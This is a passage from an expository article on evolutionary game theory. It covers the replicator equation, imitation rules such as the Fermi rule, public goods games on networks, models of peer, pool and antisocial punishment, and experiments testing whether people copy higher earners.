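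These figures are more informative about the long run than the frequency equation is. Suppose people experiment so rarely that each new strategy either disappears or takes over before the next one arrives. The population then moves between universal cooperation and universal defection, and the time it spends in each depends on the two takeover probabilities. Here it would spend only about two billionths of its time in universal cooperation.

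The replicator equation alone does not determine the chance that a strategy takes over a finite population. Under proportional imitation with expected payoffs, no defector copies a cooperator, so a lone defector takes over with certainty and a lone cooperator never does. Yet proportional imitation and pairwise comparison have the same limit in infinite populations, up to a constant factor in speed. They differ in the total rate of switching in both directions, which affects only the noise. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012), in *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations*, show that the noise does not depend on the payoffs if the chances of copying in the two directions always add up to the same number. Their comparison rule has this property, but proportional imitation and the Moran process do not.

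### How long the equation remains accurate

A large enough population follows the replicator equation closely for any fixed length of time. In a population of any fixed size, however, chance eventually removes every strategy but one, so the equation becomes misleading. How soon this happens depends on the game.

When selection favours whichever strategy is rare, it keeps restoring the losing one, so the average time to takeover grows exponentially with population size, as Traulsen and Hauert report. The equation can then remain useful for longer than any real population exists. When the game has no effect on the outcome, a successful newcomer takes about M units of time to take over. Chance dominates when the product of w and M is far below 1. When the product is far above 1, selection dominates, and a rare strategy with a lower payoff almost never takes over.

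Closed orbits break down much sooner than stable mixtures, because no force returns the population to its original loop. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes for winning and losing, noise on average lowers the product of the three frequencies, which would otherwise stay constant. For example, if two strategies are each at 50% in a population of 100, one random step in either direction lowers the product of their frequencies from 0.25 to 0.2499. With three strategies and pairwise comparison, the average product falls at a rate of about 3/M. In a population of 100, it halves in about 23 units of time, and the cycles widen until a strategy disappears. Noise widens the loops of the optional public goods game in the same way.

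In a finite population, even a stable mixture is temporary. Traulsen and colleagues simulated 1,000 individuals in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the replicator equation leads to shares of one half, one third and one sixth. In a run that started close to this mixture, only one of the three strategies was left after about 400 units of time.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, extended the 2005 analysis to any number of strategies and added mutation, which brings lost strategies back. As the population size goes to infinity, their Moran process approaches the adjusted replicator equation with extra terms for mutation between strategies. They also found that when the game has no effect on fitness, there is a critical mutation rate of 1/(d + M) for d strategies and M individuals. Below this rate, nearly everyone uses the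 same strategy most of the time, and above it, mixtures are the most common state. For two strategies and 100 individuals, the critical rate is about 1%, or roughly one mutation per unit of time.

A larger population can therefore have a higher share of cooperators without any change in the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.2, a population of 50 was most often close to universal defection. With a population of 10,000 and the same mutation rate, the most likely state had about 14% cooperators. Selection still favored defection, but mutation created new cooperators faster than selection could remove them all.

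### The Fermi rule

The linear comparison rule needs a known maximum payoff difference to keep its probabilities between 0 and 1. The S-shaped curve of the Fermi rule avoids this:

p = 1/[1 + e^(−w(other's payoff − own payoff))].

The name comes from a function in statistical physics, where w corresponds to inverse temperature. Here w can be any positive number. When w is small, people choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they almost always copy a person who earns more and almost never one who earns less. The same rule results if each person has fitness e^(wπ) and copies another with a probability equal to the other's share of their combined fitness.

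With two strategies, let z = π_A − π_B. Users of B switch to A at a rate that exceeds the opposite rate by

1/(1 + e^(−wz)) − 1/(1 + e^(wz)) = tanh(wz/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a curve that rises from −1 to 1. In an infinite population, the frequency of A therefore follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[w(π_A − π_B)/2].

When selection is weak, wz is near zero and tanh(wz/2) is close to wz/2. This gives the replicator equation with its speed multiplied by the constant w/2. In the five-player public goods game, cooperation takes the following times to fall from 90% to 10%.

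| Strength of selection, w | Fermi rule | Weak-selection approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 220 | 220 |
| 1 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

The approximation is excellent up to w = 1. It fails at w = 10 because the probability of copying a better earner cannot exceed 1. As w increases, the time under the Fermi rule instead approaches 4.4, its value under "imitate the better".

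Since the payoff gap in this game is constant, the hyperbolic tangent is also constant and changes only the speed. In a game with three or more strategies, the Fermi rule can change the path and, like other nonlinear rules, let a dominated strategy survive. These results assume that people compare expected payoffs. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* contains a separate proof for people who compare what they earned in a single game.

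The Fermi rule is convenient for finite populations because it gives a simple ratio, T⁻/T⁺ = e^(−wz). In the linear public goods game this ratio is again constant, so the geometric series gives exact takeover probabilities for any strength of selection. With w = 1 and a population of 100, a lone defector in the five-player game takes over with probability 0.35.

### Public goods with changing returns

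*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) compares the Moran process and the Fermi rule in games where the multiplication factor changes in equal steps from r₁, when one person contributes, to r_N, when all N do. A rising factor represents economies of scale, and a falling factor represents diminishing returns.

Within any group, a defector still earns c more than a cooperator. But a person who starts to contribute now also changes the factor that applies to everyone else's contribution, and this can make contributing worthwhile. Averaged over random groups in a large population, the gain from cooperating is

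c{[r₁ + 2x(r_N − r₁)]/N − 1}.

With five players and a factor that rises from 1 to 6, the gain is negative when fewer than 40% of the population cooperate and positive above that, so everyone ends up defecting or everyone ends up cooperating, depending on the initial share of cooperators. If the factor falls from 7 to 3, the gain is positive only while cooperators are rare, and the population settles at 25% cooperators.

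Hauert and McAvoy set fitness in the Moran process to e^(wπ), as in the Fermi rule. The Moran process and the Fermi rule then have the same rest points, with the same stability. Under weak selection, both approach the standard replicator equation, but the Moran process is twice as fast.

The processes agree even more closely in finite populations. T⁺ and T⁻ differ between them, but in each state both processes have the same ratio T⁻/T⁺, and these ratios alone determine the chance of takeover. A lone cooperator is therefore equally likely to take over whether strategies spread through offspring or through copying, at any strength of selection. The linear versions from 2005 do not match in this way for the same w, because only the copying rule divides payoffs by Δ.

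Under weak selection in a large population, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability above 1/M if 2r_N + r₁ > 3N. When the factor rises with the number of contributors, this condition holds if the threshold frequency is below one third. Traulsen and Hauert explain that a newcomer whose strategy spreads meets its own type in a third of interactions on average during the takeover. With five players and r₁ = 1, r_N must be above 7. If r_N is 6, the threshold is 40%, and a lone newcomer of either type takes over with a probability below 1/M. A lone cooperator is still more likely to take over than a lone defector, because a larger range of starting points leads to cooperation.

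A very small population can prevent cooperation even when contributing raises the contributor's own payoff. Suppose the whole population forms a single group of five and r is 6. A lone contributor gets back 1.2 for each unit paid in and so gains 0.2, but each of the other four gains 1.2. Both processes depend on relative earnings, and defectors earn more, so cooperation tends to decline. Hauert and McAvoy describe withholding a contribution here as spite, since the defector loses some income to make the others lose even more. If groups of N form at random in a larger population of M, cooperation is favoured in the linear game only when r exceeds N(M − 1)/(M − N). For groups of five, this threshold is 5.2 in a population of 100 and 9 in a population of 10.

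### Networks

People often deal mainly with a few neighbours, friends or colleagues. The simplest model of this is a regular graph, a network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. Each person plays with these neighbours and copies from them. Whether cooperation spreads on such a network can depend on which process is used.

In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed several updating processes in a game where a cooperator pays c for each neighbour and each neighbour gains b. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* reports that cooperation prevails under this process if b/c is greater than k, the number of neighbours each individual has. Under birth-death updating, as in a Moran process on a network, an individual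 reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, and defection always prevails. The results assume weak selection, and the review *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* adds that they rest on an approximation in which an individual's strategy depends statistically only on its immediate neighbours.

The rule b/c > k follows from how strategies cluster. Neighbours copy or replace one another, so users of the same strategy end up next to each other even when payoffs hardly matter. In the formula that *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* uses for this clustering, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability

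[x(k − 2) + 1]/(k − 1),

while a defector's neighbour cooperates with probability x(k − 2)/(k − 1). Leaving one neighbour aside, a cooperator therefore has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has.

Suppose that a cooperator and a defector are neighbours and compare payoffs. The cooperator gains b from its extra cooperating neighbour, but the defector gains b from the cooperator. These benefits cancel out, so the cooperator is worse off by its costs of kc. Clustering therefore doesn't help cooperators, and defection spreads however large b is.

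Under death-birth updating, the cooperator and the defector competing for the empty site are both neighbours of the individual that died, so both received the same benefit from it. Among its other neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does. The cooperator also need not have helped its rival, who is typically two steps away. Its advantage is therefore b − kc, which is positive when b/c > k.

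*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out that death-birth updating can also describe social learning, so this contrast does not simply separate biology from culture. A person who has decided to change picks a neighbour's strategy with probability proportional to its success, without considering their own payoff. If the person's own strategy is among the candidates, the threshold for cooperation rises from k to k + 2. Copying can therefore support or undermine cooperation on a network, depending on whether people compare their neighbours with one another or with themselves.

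Several researchers have been troubled that so much depends on such a detail. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, noted that the two reproductive processes differ only in the order of events and that natural populations follow neither order strictly. They proposed a process that mixes the two. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved that under weak selection birth-death updating never favours cooperation, whatever the starting arrangement of cooperators, while death-birth updating can.

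Cooperation can benefit from the network when selection acts in the second step, among the neighbours of an individual picked at random, whichever of birth and death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers processes in which fitness affects who dies. If an individual reproduces at random and its offspring is more likely to replace an unfit neighbour, the condition for success is the same as under death-birth updating. If fitness instead affects which individual dies in the first step, and a random neighbour then fills the place, the network has no effect on the condition.

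### Public goods on a network

In a public goods game on a regular graph, each person organises a group with their k neighbours, so each group has N = k + 1 members and each person belongs to k + 1 groups. People therefore also interact with their neighbours' neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* derives equations for such games with any number of strategies, under weak selection in an infinite population.

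With the Fermi rule applied between neighbours, the equation for cooperators and defectors is the ordinary replicator equation multiplied by a constant:

dx/dt = [w(k − 2)(k + 1)/(2(k − 1))] × x(1 − x)c[r/(k + 1) − 1].

The factor k + 1 reflects the number of games each person plays. The factor (k − 2)/(k − 1) slows the process because people in clusters more often look at someone who already has the same strategy. Neither factor changes the direction, so cooperation spreads only if r exceeds k + 1, as in a well-mixed population. The network has no effect on this threshold because a co-player's contribution is worth the same to a cooperator as to a defector. Linear payoffs alone do not rule out a network effect. In the snowdrift game, where a cooperator also benefits from the work and two cooperators share its cost, the network affects the outcome under pairwise comparison.

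Death-birth updating lowers the threshold. Inserting the public goods payoffs into the paper's equation for that process shows that cooperation spreads if

r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

| Neighbours, k | Group size, N | Threshold for r under pairwise comparison | Threshold for r under death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 7.4 |

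In groups of five with r = 4.5, the population therefore moves towards universal defection under pairwise comparison and towards universal cooperation under death-birth updating. With r = 3, cooperation declines under both rules. The death-birth thresholds apply to networks without triangles, where no two of a person's neighbours are neighbours of each other. Triangles appear to make no difference under pairwise comparison.

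These conclusions depend more on weak selection. In lattice simulations with proportional imitation, Hauert and colleagues found that cooperators survived the compulsory game once r was at least about 3.9. The smallest neighbourhood on a square lattice gives groups of five, for which the weak-selection theory requires r to exceed 5. When payoffs strongly affect copying, the game shapes the clusters, and cooperators and defectors can coexist. Under weak selection, clusters form as they would if payoffs had no effect on copying, and the theory has no such coexistence for the linear game.

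## Punishment spread by social learning, 2004 to 2024

Cooperators who leave the game or cluster on a network may escape defectors, but they cannot punish them. In many experiments, people pay to fine group members who don't contribute, and contributions rise as a result. The copying interpretation let researchers ask whether punishment could spread among people who only imitate higher earners, and whether imitation might lead a group to fund something like a police force, which is hard to picture as an inherited trait.

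### Peer punishment

Under peer punishment, players pay to fine the defectors in their group after the game. In the 2004 model of Hauert and colleagues, each fine takes β from the defector and costs the punisher γ. Punishers contribute to the pool and fine defectors. Cooperators contribute but fine nobody, which makes them second-order free riders, because they benefit when punishers deter defection but don't share the expense.

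Let w be the frequency of punishers and y that of defectors, and let B be what a player expects to receive from the others' contributions. The expected payoffs are

cooperators: B − c(1 − r/N)

defectors: B − (N − 1)βw

punishers: B − c(1 − r/N) − (N − 1)γy.

Defectors therefore earn less than cooperators when the frequency of punishers exceeds

w* = c(1 − r/N)/[(N − 1)β].

In the five-player game with r = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, this threshold is 0.4/4, or 10%. If γ is 0.3 and there are no cooperators, punishers themselves earn more than defectors only when their share exceeds 31%. A lone punisher among defectors earns 1.6 less than they do, losing 0.4 by contributing and 1.2 by fining four people.

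When there are no defectors, punishers and cooperators earn the same, so every mixture of the two is a rest point of the replicator equation. If more than 10% of the population are punishers, a few newly arrived defectors die out. But while defectors are present, punishers spend money punishing them and cooperators don't, so each failed invasion leaves slightly fewer punishers. Random disturbances eventually push the share of punishers below 10%, and then defectors take over. Hauert and colleagues conclude that in the long run this model predicts the same outcome as a game without punishment, which conflicts with the experiments.

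The full model has a fourth strategy, defecting while punishing other defectors, but it doesn't change the outcome. The growth rates of punishers and defectors have the same sum as those of cooperators and this fourth type. The frequency of punishers times that of defectors, divided by the frequency of cooperators times that of the fourth type, therefore stays constant, which reduces the problem from three dimensions to two.

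The copying rule affects how long punishment lasts. As defectors become rare, the payoff difference between punishers and cooperators shrinks, so under proportional imitation punishers almost stop copying cooperators. Under "imitate the better", a punisher who observes a cooperator copies them, however small the difference. In an example with r = 1.5, c = 4, β = 2 and γ = 1, the population under this rule reaches universal defection without the long period of cooperation that the replicator equation allows.

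Reputation can make punishing worthwhile. Suppose players sometimes know their co-players' types, and contributors occasionally withhold their contribution when they know that nobody else in the group punishes. Punishers then receive more contributions than cooperators, even when no one is a habitual defector. The line of rest points disappears, and the population ends up with either all punishers or all defectors, depending on where it starts. In numerical simulations, a substantial range of starting points led to punishment even when contributors rarely withheld contributions in this way.

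### Punishers and the option to stay out

Reputation can keep punishers common, but it doesn't explain how they become common. The game theorist Andrew Colman remarked that the puzzle of why people cooperate had only been replaced by the puzzle of why they punish. In 2005, James Fowler proposed that letting people opt out of the public goods game would solve this second puzzle. In his model, however, a single cooperator could run the public good alone, and punishers could fine cooperators for not punishing even when there was no defector to punish.

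*Punishing and Abstaining for Public Goods* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) offered an alternative with a more explicit economic basis. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) describes two possible outcomes in an infinite population, depending on where it starts. Either punishers disappear and the population cycles among cooperators, defectors and loners, or it settles into some mixture of cooperators and punishers. The dynamics are also structurally unstable, meaning that a small change to the model can lead to a different kind of behaviour. The replicator equation therefore left open whether rare punishers could succeed.

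Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, modelled a finite population of 100 people interacting in groups of five, with r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.3. People copied others through a Moran process, in which higher earners attract more imitators. Occasionally someone tried another strategy at random, but so rarely that the long-run outcome depended only on each strategy's chances of taking over the population from another.

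| Newcomer | Existing population | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Loner | Defectors | 25% |
| Defector | Cooperators | 8% |
| Cooperator | Loners | 7% |
| Punisher | Loners | 7% |
| Cooperator | Punishers | 1% |
| Punisher | Cooperators | 1% |

Loners thus give way to punishers as easily as to cooperators, because neither type meets any defectors. Defectors soon take over a population of cooperators, but only cooperators can replace a population of punishers, and only by chance, since the two types earn the same. In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and this balance determines the share of time it spends in each.

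| Game | Punishers | Cooperators | Loners | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% |

In the compulsory game, cooperators can still replace punishers and defectors can still replace cooperators, but practically nothing can replace defectors. The option to stay out gives the population a way back to cooperation. Fining loners as well reduces cooperation, because a single punisher then has to fine almost everyone, and the chance of replacing loners drops from 7% to 0.5%. The model implies that cooperation is unlikely to recover once defectors take over in a public goods problem that nobody can opt out of, and Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example.

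The punishers' success depends on chance. Under the replicator equation, no strategy ever disappears, so punishers never face a population made up only of loners. *Exploration dynamics* gives the exact share of time each strategy prevails when people always copy a higher earner. In a population of M people, the share is (M + 2)/(M + 8) for punishers and 2/(M + 8) for each of the other three strategies. With 100 people, the punishers' share is 94%, and it rises with population size because cooperators need about M attempts to replace punishers by luck. *Public Goods With Punishment and Abstaining in Finite and Infinite Populations* (2008) also attributes the pivotal role of abstaining to the randomness of finite populations.

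These results assume that people who experiment are equally likely to try any of the other strategies. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) found that other reasonable assumptions lead to less cooperation. With the 2007 takeover chances, the punishers' share of the time would fall from 72% to about 42% if loners tried punishing only a tenth as often as contributing.

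Frequent experimenting can change which strategy is most common. Traulsen and colleagues argue that people explore far more often than genes mutate. They report that about 20% of players cooperate in compulsory games without punishment, although defecting always earns more. They therefore raised the exploration rate, the share of strategy updates that are random. In a compulsory game with punishers, defectors dominated when this rate was low, but cooperators were the most common type when it was 0.5.

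Defecting is less profitable than cooperating when the share of punishers exceeds the threshold w*, here 10% of the population. If half of all updates are random, each of the three strategies keeps at least a sixth of the population on average, so the average share of punishers is above w*. Cooperators then gain the most, since they avoid both the fines and the cost of imposing them. This effect depends on exploration but not on a small population, because the equilibrium also exists when the population size M is infinite.

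### Paying for punishment in advance

Groups that share irrigation systems, fisheries or mountain meadows have often set up their own enforcement, for instance by hiring a guard, instead of leaving sanctions to individuals. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) asked whether people who merely copy higher earners would develop such enforcement.

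Their pool punishers pay a fee G into a punishment fund before the game, whether or not anyone defects. Each defector then pays a fine of B for every pool punisher in the group. Peer punishers work as before. Under second-order punishment, people who contribute to the public good but not to the punishment are also punished. Contributions benefit only the other players. The parameter values are N = 5, r = 3, c = σ = 1, M = 100 and B = G = β = γ = 0.7.

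If people following the Fermi rule always copy higher earners and rarely explore, the chance that one person's strategy takes over the population is simple to work out. A lone contributor among loners finds no partner and earns the same σ as they do. The next change is equally likely to remove this person or to add a second contributor, and two contributors earn more than the loners and take over, so the chance is 1/2. Between cooperators and peer punishers it is 1/M, because they earn the same, and in all other cases it is 0 or 1. These probabilities determine the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the optional game.

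| Punishment available | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Peer punishers | Pool punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – |
| Peer, with or without second-order punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% | – |
| Pool, without second-order punishment | 29% | 29% | 29% | – | 14% |
| Pool, with second-order punishment | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Both, without second-order punishment | 2% | 2% | 1% | 95% | 0.3% |
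| Both, with second-order punishment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Second-order punishment makes no difference to peer punishers because they can't recognise a cooperator who doesn't punish until there is a defector to punish, and cooperators, defectors and peer punishers almost never meet when exploration is rare. Pool punishers don't have this problem, because anyone can see who has paid into the fund.

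Once everyone funds the pool, nobody earns more by switching strategy. A person who stops paying the fee saves 0.7 but owes four fines totalling 2.8. A defector saves 1.7 and owes the same fines, and a loner gives up 1.3 to earn 1. Pool punishers earn 1.3 each, while peer punishers in a population without defectors earn 2 because they have nobody to fine. People who copy higher earners still end up with pool punishment, despite its lower payoff, because pool punishers fine peer punishers for not paying the fee.

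Pool punishment also survives much higher exploration rates than peer punishment does. Under peer punishment, a rate of around 0.01 is enough to destroy cooperation and leave mostly loners.

Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010), in *Social Control and the Social Contract*, also worked out the infinite-population limit. With second-order pool punishment and the option to stay out, the replicator equation leads to all pool punishers or all loners, depending on the starting population. The equation therefore explains why pool punishment is stable, but a population of loners needs exploration and chance to adopt it. When participation is compulsory, universal pool punishment and universal defection are both stable. Finite populations with strong copying end up defecting, because they can almost never leave universal defection once they reach it.

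Laboratory evidence supports the role of second-order punishment. According to IIASA, an international research institute in Austria where Sigmund worked, players increasingly moved from peer to pool punishment when the rules allowed sanctions against those who did not fund the pool. Without such sanctions, peer punishment prevailed, but cooperation was less stable. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain who sets up the pool or who controls the enforcers.

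### Punishing the cooperators

In these models, nobody pays to fine people for contributing. Experiments in several countries have found antisocial punishment, in which people who contribute little pay to fine those who contribute a lot. Rand and Nowak argued in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (2011) that the case for punishment depends on leaving this behaviour out.

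In Rand and Nowak's model, a player can cooperate, defect or stay out, and can decide separately whether to punish each of these three types. Three actions and eight ways of punishing make 24 strategies. They drew 100,000 random sets of parameters and calculated how common each strategy would be if new ones arrived rarely. Without punishment, cooperation averaged 34%. It rose to 87% when only cooperators could punish and they could punish only defectors, and fell back to 34% when all 24 strategies were available.

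Every type can use punishment to keep out the type that would otherwise replace it. Defectors can resist loners by fining them, and loners can resist cooperators the same way. The cycle can therefore stop at any of the three actions, so cooperation loses its special advantage. On average, strategies that punish cooperators made up 40% of the population, about as much as those that punish defectors (41%) or loners (37%). In the compulsory game, defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type.

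Much of this depends on loners who avoid the joint project but seek out its participants to fine them. Rand and Nowak concede that this may seem strange, but reply that such loners outcompete loners who leave others alone. They also ran two online experiments. In one, people who took the loner's income in an optional game contributed less when they had to play. In the other, people who took the loner's income punished high contributors more. These results fit the model, although Rand and Nowak call the evidence preliminary and note other possible explanations.

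In some later models, punishment of defectors can still win under certain conditions. Some of these models rely on networks or reputation, and in others people see what kind of institution they would be joining before they decide to take part. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021), punishment can win without needing any of these. In groups of nine, cooperators can fund a pool that fines defectors, and defectors can fund one that fines cooperators. Each pool also fines people on its own side who don't pay into it. The money in a pool is multiplied before it becomes fines.

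When punishment and the public good both gave high returns, cooperators who punished took over, even in a well-mixed population whose members could not opt out. When only punishment was effective, defectors who punished took over. The replicator equation and simulations of 10,000 individuals gave similar results. But all strategies started about equally common, so about a quarter of the population funded the cooperators' pool from the beginning. The result answers the objection that antisocial punishment must cancel the benefits of punishment, but it doesn't show how punishers would succeed when rare.

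### Fixed fines, a quorum and shared costs

Second-order free riding disappears if everyone who takes part must pay for the sanctions. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki 2013) models an authority that charges an entrance fee and divides a total fine of δ per participant among the defectors in the group. In a full group of n, a lone defector pays nδ, while defectors in a group with no cooperators pay δ each. A compulsory game therefore has two stable outcomes, universal cooperation and universal defection, when δ lies between c/n and c, where c is the cost of contributing. If people can stay out, cooperation wins in the long run from any starting point. The replicator equation produces this result without the chance events of a finite population.

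Bianca Ishikawa and José Fontanari returned to sanctions that people may decline to fund in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024). Nobody can opt out of their game. In earlier models, fines grew with the number of punishers, so a large institution could impose absurdly high ones. In this model, a defector pays a fixed fine β, and a cooperator who doesn't support the institution pays a smaller fine, αβ. The fines apply only if the group has at least K punishers. With fewer than K, each punisher still pays G. With K or more, the punishers share a total cost of GK, so each additional punisher reduces what the others pay.

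Ishikawa and Fontanari concentrate on large groups, where institutions make more sense than individual retaliation. Let q = K/N be the required share of punishers in a group, and let w again be their share of the population. As N grows with q fixed, the share of punishers in each group approaches w, so the institution works in almost every group if w is above q and in almost none if w is below it. Everyone receives the same amount from other people's contributions. Without that amount, the expected payoffs are as follows.

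| Strategy | w below q | w above q |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | −c | −c − αβ |
| Defector | 0 | −β |
| Punisher | −c − G | −c − Gq/w |

The term Gq/w is the total cost GK divided among wN punishers. When everyone punishes, w is 1 and each pays Gq. A population of punishers is therefore stable if

Gq < αβ and c + Gq < β.

Supporting the institution must cost less than the fine on cooperators, and supporting it and contributing to the public good must together cost less than the fine on defectors. The multiplication factor r does not affect these conditions, because a player's own contribution benefits only the others.

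Universal defection is stable whatever the fines are. A few punishers among defectors can't reach the quorum, so nobody is fined. Each punisher then earns c + G less than a defector, and each cooperator earns c less. Higher fines therefore can't help a small minority establish a punishment institution, though they can protect one that already exists.

One of the paper's examples has groups of 50, a quorum of 10, c = 1, G = 1.5, β = 3 and α = 0.2. At full participation, each punisher pays 0.3 to punish, less than the cooperators' fine of 0.6. Adding c brings the total to 1.3, less than the defectors' fine of 3, so both conditions hold. Without cost sharing, each punisher would always pay 1.5 to punish, and cooperators would replace punishers.

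The share of punishers needed at the start depends on whom they face. According to the large-group formulas, 20%, the quorum, is enough against defectors alone. Against cooperators alone, more than half the population must punish before the cost of 0.3/w falls below 0.6. Even in groups of ten, the thresholds are similar, at 24% and 51%.

A population that starts with more cooperators and fewer defectors can therefore end up worse. Ishikawa and Fontanari started simulations of 10,000 people with 25% punishers. With 10% cooperators the punishers took over, but with 30% cooperators the defectors did. At 25% punishers, supporting the institution costs 1.2, twice the fine on cooperators, so cooperators spread faster than punishers. If there are too many cooperators, the punishers fall below the quorum before the cost of the institution drops enough, and then nobody fines the remaining defectors.

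These simulations closely followed the replicator equation far from the boundary between the two outcomes. Near the boundary, with about 11% cooperators, the result depended on chance. Two of the four runs there ended with all punishers, one with all cooperators and one with all defectors.

Chance matters more when the fine on cooperators is too low. With α = 0.05, cooperators pay only 0.15, less than the 0.3 that each punisher pays at full participation. Under the replicator equation, punishers first reduce defectors to very low numbers, cooperators then replace the punishers, and the few surviving defectors take over. In a finite population, the last defector may disappear before the institution collapses. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated populations of 100 to 20,000 people without exploration, with punishers making up half of each population at the start. Punishers never took over, but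 cooperators often did.

In large populations, cooperators won only if they were rare at the start, because they then took longer to replace the punishers and the institution had more time to eliminate the defectors. The initial share below which cooperators were almost certain to win shrank slowly with population size M, in proportion to M to the power −0.15. This rule puts the threshold at about 10% in a population of 100 and about 4.5% in a population of 20,000. The cooperators' victory lasts only until someone tries defecting, because no punishers remain to stop a single defector from invading.

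## Experiments on whether people copy the successful, 2010 to 2026

The punishment models assume that people copy those who earn more and rarely try anything at random. Semmann's 2003 experiment with loners showed the order in which strategies tend to replace one another, but it could not identify the rule people follow when they switch. From 2010 on, researchers tried to measure that rule by recording what each person saw and then did.

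### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, analysed the choices of 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn. The students played 25 rounds in groups of 16. A computer placed each group on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, a student either cooperated with all four or defected against all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore paid 10 cents more per neighbour whatever the neighbour did, a constant gap like the one in the linear public goods game. After each round, the students saw their own choice and earnings and those of each neighbour.

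In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same throughout. In the other ten, the computer reshuffled the grid every round, which should have broken up any clusters of cooperators. Reshuffling made no significant difference. Cooperation started at about 70% in both treatments and then declined, and stable clusters did not form even among fixed neighbours.

Traulsen and colleagues first tested "imitate the best", a rule under which people copy the strategy of whoever earned the most among their neighbours and themselves. In the groups with fixed neighbours, 38% of choices violated this rule at the start. That share shrank by about 4% of its value per round, to about 15% at the end.

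A student who tossed a coin between the two strategies would agree with the rule half the time, so 62% agreement is only 12 percentage points better than chance. If everyone either copied the best or chose at random, 76% of the early choices must have been random to produce 38% violations. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who mixed copying and random choice in this way, and their average cooperation did not differ significantly from the students'. With so much random choice, fixed and changing neighbours gave almost the same result in the simulations, as in the experiment.

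Random switching can be measured more directly from students who had nobody different to copy. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 cases), and cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time (45 cases). Some of these switches may have been deliberate, since, for example, a cooperator among cooperators earns the most by defecting before anyone else does.

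### How copying rose with the payoff difference

The other 4,315 choices came from students with at least one neighbour who used the other strategy. Traulsen and colleagues compared each student's earnings with those of the best-paid of these neighbours and fitted the S-shaped curve of the Fermi rule. With payoffs in euros, the estimated strength of selection was 1.20, with an error of 0.25. On the fitted curve, a student had a 50% chance of switching when both earned the same and a 77% chance when the neighbour earned a euro more.

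Cooperators and defectors reacted differently, however. Separate curves for the two give these chances of switching.

| Defector's lead in earnings | Cooperator switches to defection | Defector switches to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% |
| 0.50 euros | 61% | 22% |
| 1.00 euro | 69% | 14% |
| 1.50 euros | 75% | 9% |

Under proportional imitation nobody copies a lower earner, so the last column would contain only zeros. The replicator equation requires only that the difference between the two columns be proportional to the gap in earnings, as Schlag's theorem implies. The difference grows nearly in a straight line, from 22 to 66 percentage points, but it should start from zero. The students responded to payoffs roughly as the equation requires, but they also drifted towards defection for some reason that the comparison of payoffs does not capture. These estimates are rough,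 since the slope of the cooperators' curve is 0.67 with an error of 0.28.

The students also paid some attention to what was common. They were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had just cooperated, but the chance was still below 50%. It would have been much higher if they had been copying the majority.

These findings are discouraging for the theory of cooperation on networks. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, concluded that because people explore, neighbourhoods cannot support cooperation within the time an experiment can last. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the choices of the 400 students and found that they changed strategy in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing, and that this way of changing strategy does not promote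 cooperation.

### Changes that only look like copying

In their 2020 article *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Jelena Grujić and Tom Lenaerts address this question with a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Players' choices alone rarely show whether they are imitating. When there are two strategies, random choices will look like copying half the time, and a range of possible contributions creates another problem.

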